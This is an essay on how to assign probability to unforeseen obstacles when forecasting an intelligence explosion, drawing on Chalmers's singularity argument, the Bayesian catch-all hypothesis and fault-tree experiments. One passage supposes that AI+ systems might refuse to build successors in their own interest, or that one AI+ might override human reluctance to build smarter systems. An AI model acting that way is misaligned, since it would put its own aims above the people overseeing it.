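# Unanticipated obstacles and the catch-all problem in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

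## The singularity argument and its proviso about defeaters

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

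I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The version of the argument that philosophers have discussed most since then adds a condition, roughly that nothing gets in the way. Nobody has a complete list of the possible obstacles, so anyone estimating the probability of an intelligence explosion has to decide how much probability to assign to obstacles missing from the list.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

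The guarded version is the work of the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who uses "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion. He sorts machines into grades. "AI" without a suffix is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, for which he suggests a yardstick: as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument, slightly reworded, runs:

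1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, AI+ will follow.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, AI++ will follow.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers one "before long" plus two "soon afters", so it still loosely means within centuries. Chalmers deliberately chose long periods. Other advocates had named decades or particular years, some of which have since passed, and he thought anyone who wanted a bolder claim could reasonably read "soon after" as "within years".

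Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method that first produces AI is "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary software is usually extendible, but brain emulation may not be, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain.

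The third premise contains Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, more than the hundredfold increase Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each generation, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

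### Defeaters and other obstacles

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the industry that AI research needs, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research.

The words "a capacity they have" keep the definition of a defeater narrow. Chalmers points out that he could have called anything that would prevent a singularity a defeater, but then his conclusion would be near-trivial. It would say only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, and the same is true of any event. On the narrow definition, the argument still commits him to the claim, which a critic could deny, that people, and then their machines, will have the capacity to build systems more intelligent than themselves,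 over and over.

Things other than defeaters could therefore prevent a singularity, and Chalmers uses the wider word "obstacle" for all of them. He finds the classes of obstacle by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He says the argument requires only a cognitive capacity that amplifies itself (programming ability, perhaps), a correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about, and systems that put the capacity to use. Each class of obstacle is a way for one of these three conditions to fail.

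*Structural* obstacles are failures of self-amplification. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to arrive there. There might be higher levels that humans cannot reach. Returns might also diminish, as in the halving series above, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural worry. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. His example is that Alan Turing's generation of designers produced the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of the kind. This is suggestive, but it compares humans with each other, while the thesis concerns systems well outside the human range.

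*Correlation* obstacles arise if growth in the self-amplifying capacity does little to improve other capacities. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers leaves open how strongly these capacities correlate, but suspects that there will be enough correlations to make any explosion interesting.

*Manifestation* obstacles are defeaters in the strict sense, where the capacity exists but goes unused. Chalmers divides them into situational defeaters, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as disinclination and active prevention. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or something similar, but he expects the foreseeable energy supply to last through many generations of AI+. He is less reassuring about motivation. Most humans might turn against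 the project as it came closer, and governments might block it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might themselves decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they saw that successors were not in their interest.

Chalmers concludes that manifestation obstacles are the most serious class and that the most likely defeaters are motivational. But when he raised the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop it first. And a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent systems might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance, provided it was the first to exist; if it came later, other AI+ systems might hold it in check. Chalmers thinks it "far from obvious" that there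 will be any defeaters, but he also says that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude them, which is a reason to look outside the field for evidence about how often defeaters arise.

### Where the list is open

Chalmers's classes of defeaters cover every possible obstacle to AI++. If a capacity amplifies itself, correlates with the abilities that matter and gets used, then AI++ follows, so anything that prevents AI++ must break one of those links. He does not claim to list every defeater within each class. When he defines defeaters, he gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples, and he adds resource limitations in a footnote and again some pages later. A forecaster can therefore assign any new obstacle to a class, but the classes don't indicate how many other obstacles exist or how probable they are.

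The classes also cover whether superintelligence arrives, but not when. Chalmers's derivation of AI++ from AI+ contains no rate. To conclude that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, he also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. An obstacle that made each generation very slow to build or test would make "soon after" false without affecting self-amplification, correlation or use.

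An obstacle that nobody had named at the time of the forecast could be a defeater, in which case Chalmers's argument still holds even though superintelligence fails to appear, because the proviso allows for defeaters. Or it could show that the capacity was never there, in which case a premise is false. Chalmers admits that the line between these is blurry, and says that resource limitations could fall on either side of it. This hardly matters for his purposes, since he is defending an argument. It matters even less to a forecaster, who wants to know whether AI++ will exist and gets the same answer both ways. But a forecaster cannot set aside probability for unknown defeaters and then treat the premises as safe, because that probability also has to cover unknown obstacles that would make a premise false.

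### Turning the argument into a forecast

In the essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen writes the probability of a singularity as p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A), where A is human-level AI within a hundred years, B is an intermediate event, C is the singularity, and the bar means "given". The factors p(C|B) and p(B|A) are conditional forecasts, meaning that each gives the probability that one event will follow if another happens. Someone can be nearly certain of A and still be quite unsure about these two factors.

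The reserve is the probability that a forecaster sets aside for unlisted obstacles. (Bayesian theorists have a more formal relative of the idea, the catch-all hypothesis that everything on the list is wrong and something else is true.) Suppose a forecaster has gone through every obstacle that anyone has named and gives a 90% chance that none of them would stop human-level AI from leading to superintelligence within twenty years. Suppose the same forecaster gives a 20% chance that, even then, something unnamed would stop it. With these figures, which are purely illustrative, the forecast becomes:

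0.90 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.72

The forecast falls by 18 points, slightly less than the reserve, because the unnamed obstacle matters only in cases where none of the named ones would have prevented an explosion. In a chain like Nielsen's, the forecaster can set aside some probability for unnamed obstacles at each step or once for the whole chain, but doing both would count the same ignorance twice.

The arithmetic assumes that the unnamed obstacle is a blocking one, which prevents the outcome within the forecast period. A delaying obstacle postpones the outcome within that period, so it moves the expected date later without changing the 72%. Whether an obstacle blocks or delays depends on the period as much as on the obstacle. An eight-year setback only delays superintelligence in a twenty-year forecast, but blocks it in a five-year one. Chalmers's "within decades" is therefore much less exposed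 to unlisted obstacles than a forecast of the same event within a year or two. Two people who agree about everything that could go wrong may still need to reserve quite different probabilities for unlisted obstacles if their forecasts cover different periods.

### How commentators took the proviso

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York before the paper came out, thought the proviso made the argument empty. By his account, Chalmers said in the question period that defeaters were pretty much anything humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci complained that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounted to saying that X is true unless something proves it untrue.

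The printed paper answers much of this objection by narrowing the definition and adding the classification Pigliucci had asked for. Sorting obstacles into kinds makes the conclusion substantial enough to argue about. But the paper is less useful for forecasting, because the probability of AI++ depends on the probability of the defeaters, and a person could accept all the premises and still expect that AI++ will never exist.

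The philosopher Jesse Prinz took roughly that position in a 2012 *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on the paper. Prinz argued that a defeater is predictable. If a singularity is likely, he reasoned, then one has probably happened already and we are probably simulated beings, whose superintelligent creators would destroy us before we could threaten them. He also mentioned more ordinary threats, such as disease, environmental destruction and weapons. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered the simulation argument by saying that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. On the ordinary threats he said "perhaps so, perhaps not", and that he was "happy enough with the limited conclusion" that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That is a fair reply to a critic of the argument, but a forecaster would also need a probability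 that no defeaters occur, which the reply doesn't provide.

The reply is also slightly inconsistent about whether the list of defeaters is open. Chalmers begins by saying that superintelligence will arrive within centuries "unless certain specific defeating conditions obtain", which sounds like a closed list. Three pages later he repeats his 2010 definition, under which defeaters include catastrophes, resource limitations and a lack of interest in building successors, which suggests an open one. The list had arguably grown by then. In the symposium, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen had suggested that a shortage of values could act as a resource limitation and slow an explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers's discussion of resources had mentioned energy, finance and unspecified "social resources". He called Heylighen's point intriguing but did not think it a worry for an AI that lives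 in a rich environment. He may well be right, and although a single symposium was enough to produce this addition, one addition is weak evidence of anything.

Commentators also disagreed about which of the listed obstacles were most likely. In *Introduction*, the guest editor's preface to the symposium, Uziel Awret (2012) reports that the writer Pamela McCorduck thought "structural defeaters" more likely, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan entertained motivational ones. (Chalmers would not call a structural obstacle a defeater, since it makes a premise false.) The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued for diminishing returns, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum increase at every generation, so the objection must target the proportionality thesis behind that stipulation. He was mildly disappointed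 that no commentator had focused on this thesis, because he suspected that his whole case might depend on it.

The reply also discusses a parody that is more instructive than several of the formal objections. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley had remarked that what goes for designing machines might go for teaching people. A superteacher would be someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the analogy is worth reflecting on, and he raises doubts about the parody without reaching a verdict. He finds it far from clear that anyone can teach a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he notes that the capacity of the human brain may force diminishing returns. Those are good reasons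 for doubt, and people can give them because they have long experience of teaching. Nobody in 2012 had comparable experience of machines designing more intelligent machines, so a similar obstacle could have existed there without anyone being able to identify it.

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers asks opponents to state which obstacle they think will stop the explosion, and proponents to argue that there will be no such obstacles. Of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics, he found that four had not really engaged with his arguments. That seems a fair complaint about how they debated. But an opponent cannot name an obstacle that nobody has thought of, and a proponent who rebuts every named obstacle has not yet dealt with it either.

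## The catch-all hypothesis in Bayesian reasoning

Scientists face a version of the forecaster's problem whenever they compare theories, because the correct theory may be one that nobody has proposed. Philosophers and statisticians have argued since at least the 1960s about how to assign probabilities in that situation. Most of them use the Bayesian framework, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something and new evidence changes it by a fixed rule.

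### Why Bayes's theorem requires a complete list

The rule comes from Bayes's theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior* probability of the hypothesis, before the evidence arrives, and P(H|E) is the *posterior* probability, afterwards. P(E|H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

To calculate P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, a reasoner multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood and adds up the products. The sum is right only if the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility. If the list omits a hypothesis that could also have produced the evidence, the sum is too small, and the listed hypotheses get more probability than they should.

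The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives an example from astronomy in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990). Galileo observed that Venus has phases, which had probability one under Copernicus's theory and zero under Ptolemy's. Someone who considered only those two theories would therefore have become certain that Copernicus was right. But the phases also had probability one under Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun goes round a stationary earth and the other planets go round the sun. Brahe's system also explained better than Copernicus's why astronomers of the time could detect no shift in the positions of the stars.

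An incomplete list of hypotheses also makes it impossible to learn about any that are missing. If the listed hypotheses share all the probability, a new one has to start at zero, and updating by Bayes's theorem keeps it there. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022), a master's thesis in logic, uses general relativity as its example. A physicist who had divided all probability among the theories known in the nineteenth century could never have come to believe Einstein's, whatever the evidence.

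### "Something else"

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher Abner Shimony gave the usual remedy for an incomplete list of hypotheses its name. He added a *catch-all hypothesis*, that every other hypothesis on the list is false, which makes the list complete by construction. In a forecast of an intelligence explosion, the catch-all is that something nobody has named will prevent it.

The catch-all makes Bayes' theorem applicable, but a reasoner must then assign it a prior and a likelihood. People usually judge a theory's prior by its simplicity or its fit with accepted knowledge, but the catch-all has no content to judge. Shimony recommended leaving its prior without a number. The likelihood is even harder to assign, and Salmon calls the problem "utterly intractable". The catch-all covers every theory that nobody has yet conceived, so knowing how probable those theories make the evidence would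 require predicting the future history of science.

Statisticians had already had the same argument. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* reprints an exchange from a 1962 volume in which George Barnard complained that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. L. J. Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". He thought its probability was usually very small, but admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" would be vague.

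Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Californium might turn straight into vapour or behave like glass, and then no number would be correct. An experimenter can still calculate probabilities for the melting point by assuming that there is one. Some forecasts of superintelligence have the same form. If a forecaster gives a probability for each year in which superintelligence might arrive, and the probabilities add up to one, the forecast only describes when it will arrive, assuming that it does.

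Barnard was not satisfied and asked what the probability was that a penny would land heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, another leading Bayesian, called this an "obvious red herring". In his view, a posterior probability compares only the hypotheses that people have suggested, and if somebody suggests a brilliant new one tomorrow, statisticians add it. M. S. Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then go from probability zero one day to more than zero the next. Lindley answered that his prior for unsuggested hypotheses was not zero but ε, the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and added: "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley said he did not care what ε was as long as it was not 1.

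I. J. Good, who three years later published the argument for an intelligence explosion, suggested a conditional bet, which the parties call off if the condition fails. Barnard said that was not the aim. E. S. Pearson said that Bayesians start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

Lindley's position is consistent, and it works for a scientist choosing which of several theories to test next. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence, because whatever they spend on preparing is spent even if an unlisted obstacle turns up. Barnard was right on this point. A forecaster who wants to guide decisions has to say how large ε is, or at least how much the forecast depends on it.

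### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster assigns prior probabilities for the twenty years after AI first automates AI research: 0.6 to an intelligence explosion, 0.3 to a listed obstacle preventing one, and 0.1 to an unlisted obstacle preventing one. Early in the period, evidence arrives that AI research has become much faster. The forecaster puts the likelihood of this evidence at 0.5 if an explosion is coming and 0.1 if a listed obstacle will prevent it. Its likelihood under the catch-all, an unlisted obstacle, is unknown, so call it x.

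The products of prior and likelihood are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.1x, which gives

P(explosion | evidence) = 0.30 / (0.33 + 0.1x)

| Likelihood x under the catch-all | Explosion | Listed obstacle | Unlisted obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Leaving the catch-all out of the calculation also gives 0.91, so it has the same effect as the implausible assumption that AI research could not have become faster if an unlisted obstacle lay ahead.

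Here x is easier to estimate than in the case of Barnard's penny, because a forecaster can ask when an unknown obstacle would begin to matter. If it would hold back AI research from the start, then faster research was improbable and x is low. If it would matter only once AI systems were far beyond human ability, then the early years would look the same as those of an explosion, and x would be about 0.5, the same as for the explosion itself. The posterior for an explosion is then 0.79, and the probability of an unlisted obstacle rises from 0.10 to 0.13, because the evidence counts heavily against only the listed obstacles.

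More evidence of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose many more independent pieces arrive, each with a likelihood of 0.5 under an explosion, 0.1 under a listed obstacle and 0.5 under an unlisted one. The probability of a listed obstacle falls almost to zero, but the probability of an explosion only approaches 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. To go higher, the forecaster needs evidence that is less probable under an unlisted obstacle than under an explosion, and if the obstacle acts late, that evidence also comes late.

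The result depends on the reserve as well as on x. If the forecaster raises the reserve to 0.3 and keeps the other two priors in the same proportion, the posterior probability of an explosion falls from 0.91 at x = 0 to 0.42 at x = 1. Bayes's theorem does not determine the right reserve, so the forecaster has to estimate it from another source, such as records of how often engineered systems fail for reasons that nobody foresaw.

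### Comparing only the listed hypotheses

Salmon's response is to give up judging theories one at a time and only compare them with each other. Write out Bayes's theorem for a theory T₁ and again for a rival T₂. Both versions have the same denominator, so when one divides the first equation by the second, the denominator cancels and takes the catch-all with it:

P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) × P(E|T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E|T₂)]

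An explosion is ten times as probable as a listed obstacle (0.30 against 0.03) in every row of the table, so the forecaster can be sure of that ratio without knowing anything about x.

This works well for Salmon's purpose, which is to explain how scientists rationally prefer one theory to another. He does not count the catch-all as a competitor, because it is not a genuine scientific theory. But a forecaster can't work out how probable an explosion is from the ratio alone. A ratio of ten to one is compatible with a probability of 0.91, 0.70 or 0.05, depending on how much probability is reserved for the catch-all. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom makes the corresponding objection about science in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*. He argues that a theory's support relative to its known rivals has no obvious connection with its being close to the truth, unless there are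 grounds for thinking that no serious rival remains unconceived.

Rowbottom also doubts that the ratios are secure. Scientists usually need a model to get a prediction out of a theory, and they may not have thought of the right model yet. Physicists took more than a century to see what Newton's mechanics implied for many systems, partly because they lacked the mathematical reformulations that made the calculations possible. The 0.5 and the 0.1 in the example are open to the same doubt because they depend on a model of how fast research should go if an explosion is coming. A better model could change them even if nobody discovered a new obstacle.

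### When an improbable hypothesis matters

Many Bayesians take a different shortcut, ignoring the remaining theories when the known ones have nearly all the prior probability. They assume this still gives approximately the right posterior, but Branden Fitelson and Neil Thomason show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (2008) that it sometimes doesn't.

Their main example is an urn of 10¹⁵ balls, filled according to a series of coin tosses. There is a probability of about one half that every ball but one is marked A, about one quarter that every ball but one is marked B, and so on through the alphabet. In each of these cases, the remaining ball is marked Z. The last possibility, with a probability of about 1.5 in a hundred million, is that every ball is marked Z. Someone then draws a Z. If the reasoner has dropped the least probable theories, including the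 all-Z theory, the probability of the A theory stays at about one half, because all the remaining theories made a Z equally improbable. If the reasoner has kept them, the probability of the A theory falls to less than one in a million, and the all-Z theory becomes almost certain.

They conclude that a reasoner may ignore improbable theories only if at least one theory in the calculation gave the evidence a reasonably high likelihood, or if the reasoner is certain that no omitted theory did. They suspect that often in the history of science neither condition held, because important discoveries tend to begin with observations that surprise everyone.

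The worked example satisfies the likelihood condition because faster AI research had a likelihood of 0.5 if an explosion was coming, so a reserve of 0.1 could not push the posterior below 0.70. Suppose instead that AI systems took over most AI research, progress then slowed, and investigators ruled out every listed obstacle as the cause. That evidence might have a likelihood of only 0.01 under both the explosion and the listed obstacles. With x at 0.5, the probability of an explosion falls to 0.006 / 0.059, or about 0.10, and the catch-all rises from 0.10 to 0.85. Without the catch-all, the forecaster would have calculated a 0.67 probability of an explosion from the same evidence.

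Whether a likelihood is "reasonably high" depends on how finely one describes the evidence. Any detailed record of several years of AI research is improbable under every hypothesis, just as any particular sequence of a hundred coin tosses is improbable for a fair coin. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether some unlisted hypothesis could have made the record much more probable than the listed ones did. No formula can settle this, but a forecaster can usually notice when events have surprised the proponents of every listed view.

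### Adding a new hypothesis to the list

Eventually someone will name an obstacle that was not on the forecaster's list, and the forecaster will have to assign it a probability. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a procedure for this, open-minded Bayesianism, in 2016. *Bayesian learning* (Rianne de Heide, 2021) describes and tests its versions.

In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior, τ, and a likelihood, but both remain symbols without values. The priors of the listed hypotheses are their ordinary priors multiplied by (1 − τ). The "silent" version leaves the catch-all unstated and makes every probability conditional on the list, as Lindley did. In both versions, the catch-all stands for the set of probability assignments that no listed hypothesis supplies, so it corresponds to a range of likelihoods. When a new hypothesis appears, the vocal reasoner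 splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, which leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged.

In the worked example, suppose someone names a new obstacle and the forecaster moves 0.04 from the reserve to it, leaving 0.06 in the catch-all. The explosion and the old obstacles keep their priors of 0.6 and 0.3. Because the new obstacle is specific, the forecaster can work out how probable it made the existing evidence. If that probability is 0.5, the posterior for an explosion becomes 0.30 / (0.35 + 0.06x), and its range narrows from 0.70–0.91 to 0.73–0.86 without any new evidence.

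One of several problems with the procedure is that leaving τ without a value makes the posterior unclear. If τ can be anything between 0 and 1, the probability of an explosion in the example can be anything between 0 and 0.91. De Heide adds that only a definite value of τ clearly limits how much probability a new hypothesis can take.

The philosopher John Earman raised another difficulty in 1992, when he described new theories as "shaven off" the catch-all. Each theory takes some of the catch-all's remaining probability, so later theories start with less, and eventually a good theory may start with too little to have a chance of acceptance. This conflicts with a principle that Shimony himself defended. In *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, he calls it the "tempering condition": a seriously proposed hypothesis should get a high enough prior that it could be accepted by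 the end of the investigation. But he also thought that if scientists let the suspicion of unspecified errors undermine every test, scepticism would halt inquiry.

An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one is practically certain to converge on the truth as evidence accumulates. De Heide proves that open-minded Bayesians lose this guarantee, even after the true hypothesis has joined their list, because people can keep proposing new hypotheses that fit all the past data perfectly, and each of these can overtake the true one for a while. Open-minded Bayesians can restore the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting the old evidence. They set its likelihood on that evidence equal to the probability they had already assigned to the evidence, so only later evidence can favour the new hypothesis.

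De Heide's rule is sensible for anyone who explains a disappointing year in AI with an obstacle invented afterwards. In the example just given, the new obstacle would no longer get its 0.5. But the rule would also exclude some good evidence. Physicists took general relativity more seriously because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and under the rule that would not have counted.

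### Growing awareness

Economists and decision theorists study the same problem under the name *awareness growth*, which covers any case where someone starts to consider a possibility that had not occurred to them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. If an explosion was twice as probable as a listed obstacle before the new possibility came to mind, it is still twice as probable afterwards. Earman's shaving-off is a special case of this rule.

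The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson produced a counterexample in 2021, and Romanovskiy builds two more on it. Becoming aware of a new possibility can change how strongly old evidence supports a hypothesis. Suppose somebody points out that AI laboratories might be measuring the speed of their research in a way that would show an increase whether or not anything important had changed. This possibility is compatible with both an explosion and the listed obstacles, but it makes the reports of faster research much less surprising if a listed obstacle lies ahead. If the likelihood of those reports rises from 0.1 to 0.3 under the listed obstacles and stays at 0.5 under an explosion, an explosion is only 3.3 times as probable as a listed obstacle, instead of ten times. The reserve for unlisted obstacles would not have covered this mistake, because the mistake was in a likelihood.

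Romanovskiy still treats the rule as a default that changes a person's beliefs as little as possible, to be dropped when the new possibility bears on the old ones. For the harder cases, he describes a proposal by the philosopher Michael Strevens. The reasoner keeps a record of all the evidence. When a new possibility comes up, they assign new priors to the enlarged list and apply Bayes's theorem to the whole record again. This is laborious and leaves open how to choose the new priors, but it always gives a Bayesian some way to respond to awareness growth.

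Romanovskiy also finds that the existing arguments for *always* including a catch-all fail. A person choosing between heads and tails doesn't need one. This does little to justify leaving one out of a forecast of an intelligence explosion, since hardly anybody believes the list of obstacles is complete.

### Unconceived alternatives in past science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for evidence about the catch-all in the history of science. In a 2006 book, he studied cases in which scientists ruled out every rival they could think of and concluded that the remaining theory was true, but other scientists later proposed a plausible alternative that the first group had not thought of. He inferred that today's fundamental theories probably also have plausible alternatives that no one has thought of.

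Samuel Ruhmkorff states the argument in Bayesian terms in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2015). If scientists can eliminate the listed rivals but get no evidence against the catch-all, the probability of their best theory cannot exceed its prior divided by the sum of that prior and the catch-all's. The same calculation limited the forecaster to 0.86. If Stanford is right, there is probably at least one unconceived theory as plausible as the best known one. The catch-all should then get at least as much prior probability as the best theory, which puts the limit at about one half.

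Ruhmkorff objects that the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, which doesn't make it probable that alternatives exist in any particular case. If a proofreader misses most misprints, finding none on a page doesn't show that it is clean, but the poor record doesn't show that the page has misprints either. The episodes also all ended with somebody proposing a new theory, so they were bound to include alternatives. I think the objection defeats the claim that every theory's probability is at most one half, but not Rowbottom's version, which doesn't infer anything about the present from the past. Rowbottom only asks why anyone should be confident that a theory's probability would hold up if all the unconceived alternatives became known.

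The historical argument also affects how to update after a discovery. When Wenmackers and Romeijn's reasoner finds a new hypothesis, the catch-all shrinks. Ruhmkorff notes that on Stanford's view it might have to grow, because the discovery is further evidence that people overlook things. Both can be reasonable. If a forecaster expected to find about one new obstacle a year and found one, moving probability out of the catch-all is enough. If the forecaster had thought the list of obstacles nearly complete, the catch-all was probably too small to begin with.

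A list of hypotheses can also be complete and still be unhelpful. In Ruhmkorff's example, modern humans evolved in Africa only, elsewhere only, in both, or not at all, and those options exhaust the possibilities. But as genetic data accumulated, researchers began comparing theories about how much various archaic populations had contributed, and the four options were too general to test. Chalmers's classes of obstacles have the same limitation. They cover everything that could prevent superintelligence, but the hypothesis that some structural obstacle exists doesn't determine how probable a year of faster AI research would be.

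Ruhmkorff thinks that science might eventually produce evidence that a list of hypotheses is complete, such as long stability despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives, but that this may take generations. In the meantime, he tentatively allows scientists a range of probabilities for the catch-all, partly because an obligation to doubt their best theories might disrupt their work. That reason doesn't apply to forecasters, whose job does not depend on believing any particular forecast. Still, if current evidence leaves the catch-all as uncertain as he suggests, two careful forecasters could reserve quite different probabilities for it without either making a mistake.

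### When a failed search is evidence

If people have looked hard for further obstacles and found none, it seems the reserve should shrink. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) work out when this kind of reasoning is valid for a scientific theory to which researchers have found no alternative despite years of effort. Particle physicists reasoned this way from the 1980s about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Well before the Large Hadron Collider found signs of the mechanism, they were confident that it would.

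The argument goes through the unknown number of alternatives. If there are few, a failed search is more probable, and the theory is also more likely to agree with all past and future observations. So a failed search raises the probability that there are few alternatives, which in turn raises the probability of the theory. To turn this into a theorem, Dawid and colleagues assume:

- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failed search has no further bearing on the theory.
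- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- There is real uncertainty about the number, and at least one difference in the number makes a difference to both the search and the theory.

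Under these assumptions, a failed search for alternatives always gives the theory some support. In the proof, the amount of support is a sum of terms. Each term multiplies the effect of the number of alternatives on the search by its effect on the theory. No term is negative and at least one is positive. The result holds even for a sceptic who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

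The theorem doesn't establish how much a failed search for alternatives supports a theory, and the support may be very small. A failed search also raises the probability that the problem is too hard for current science, and Dawid and colleagues concede that it may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. They suggest judging the strength of such an argument by the record of similar theories. If theories from the same research programme have usually made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them. Intelligence explosions have no such record, and the nearest substitute is the record of forecasts about other technologies.

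The same reasoning applies to obstacles. Suppose an unlisted obstacle exists with probability 0.1, and a search finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding an existing obstacle, the probability falls to about 0.02. If it had a 10% chance, the probability falls only to about 0.09. If the forecaster considers these two cases equally likely, the probability falls to about 0.06.

That last figure is correct only if how hard obstacles are to find is independent of how many there are, which seems doubtful for obstacles to superintelligence. A process nobody has experienced is hard to search for obstacles, and it is also where we would expect people to have overlooked the most. Suppose that the probability of an unlisted obstacle is 0.18 if the search is hard and 0.02 if it is easy, which still averages 0.1. A failed search then lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.084 instead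 of 0.058, which is little more than a third of the reduction under independence.

The weight a forecaster should give to a search that finds no obstacles therefore depends on who searched and how. Philosophers and forecasters who argue about an intelligence explosion can find obstacles that follow from what is already known. Engineers who try to automate AI research can also run into obstacles that nobody would have thought of, so their failure to find any would be stronger evidence that none exist.

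## Experiments on how people judge "everything else"

Bayes's theorem leaves the size of the reserve to the forecaster's judgement, and psychologists have tested judgements of this kind since the 1970s. They usually give one group of people a list of possible causes that ends with a category such as "all other problems", and ask what share of the total belongs in each category. They then ask another group the same question with some of the causes removed from the list. The second group's share for "other" should be larger by the amount the first group assigned to the removed causes.

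### A car that won't start

The best-known experiment used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, note that designers sometimes choose among the many possible formats inadvertently. They tested whether the format changes people's estimates.

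*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later review by the same three psychologists, describes the experiment. College students looked at a fault tree of reasons a car fails to start and estimated how many of every hundred failures each branch caused. The full tree named six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and ended with "All Other Problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

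Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other" and a total of 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. To agree with the first group, it should have put 46.8% under "other", but it put 14%. Most of the 39% went to the branches it did see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | "Other" needed to agree with the full tree | Share of the removed probability that reached "other" |
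|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

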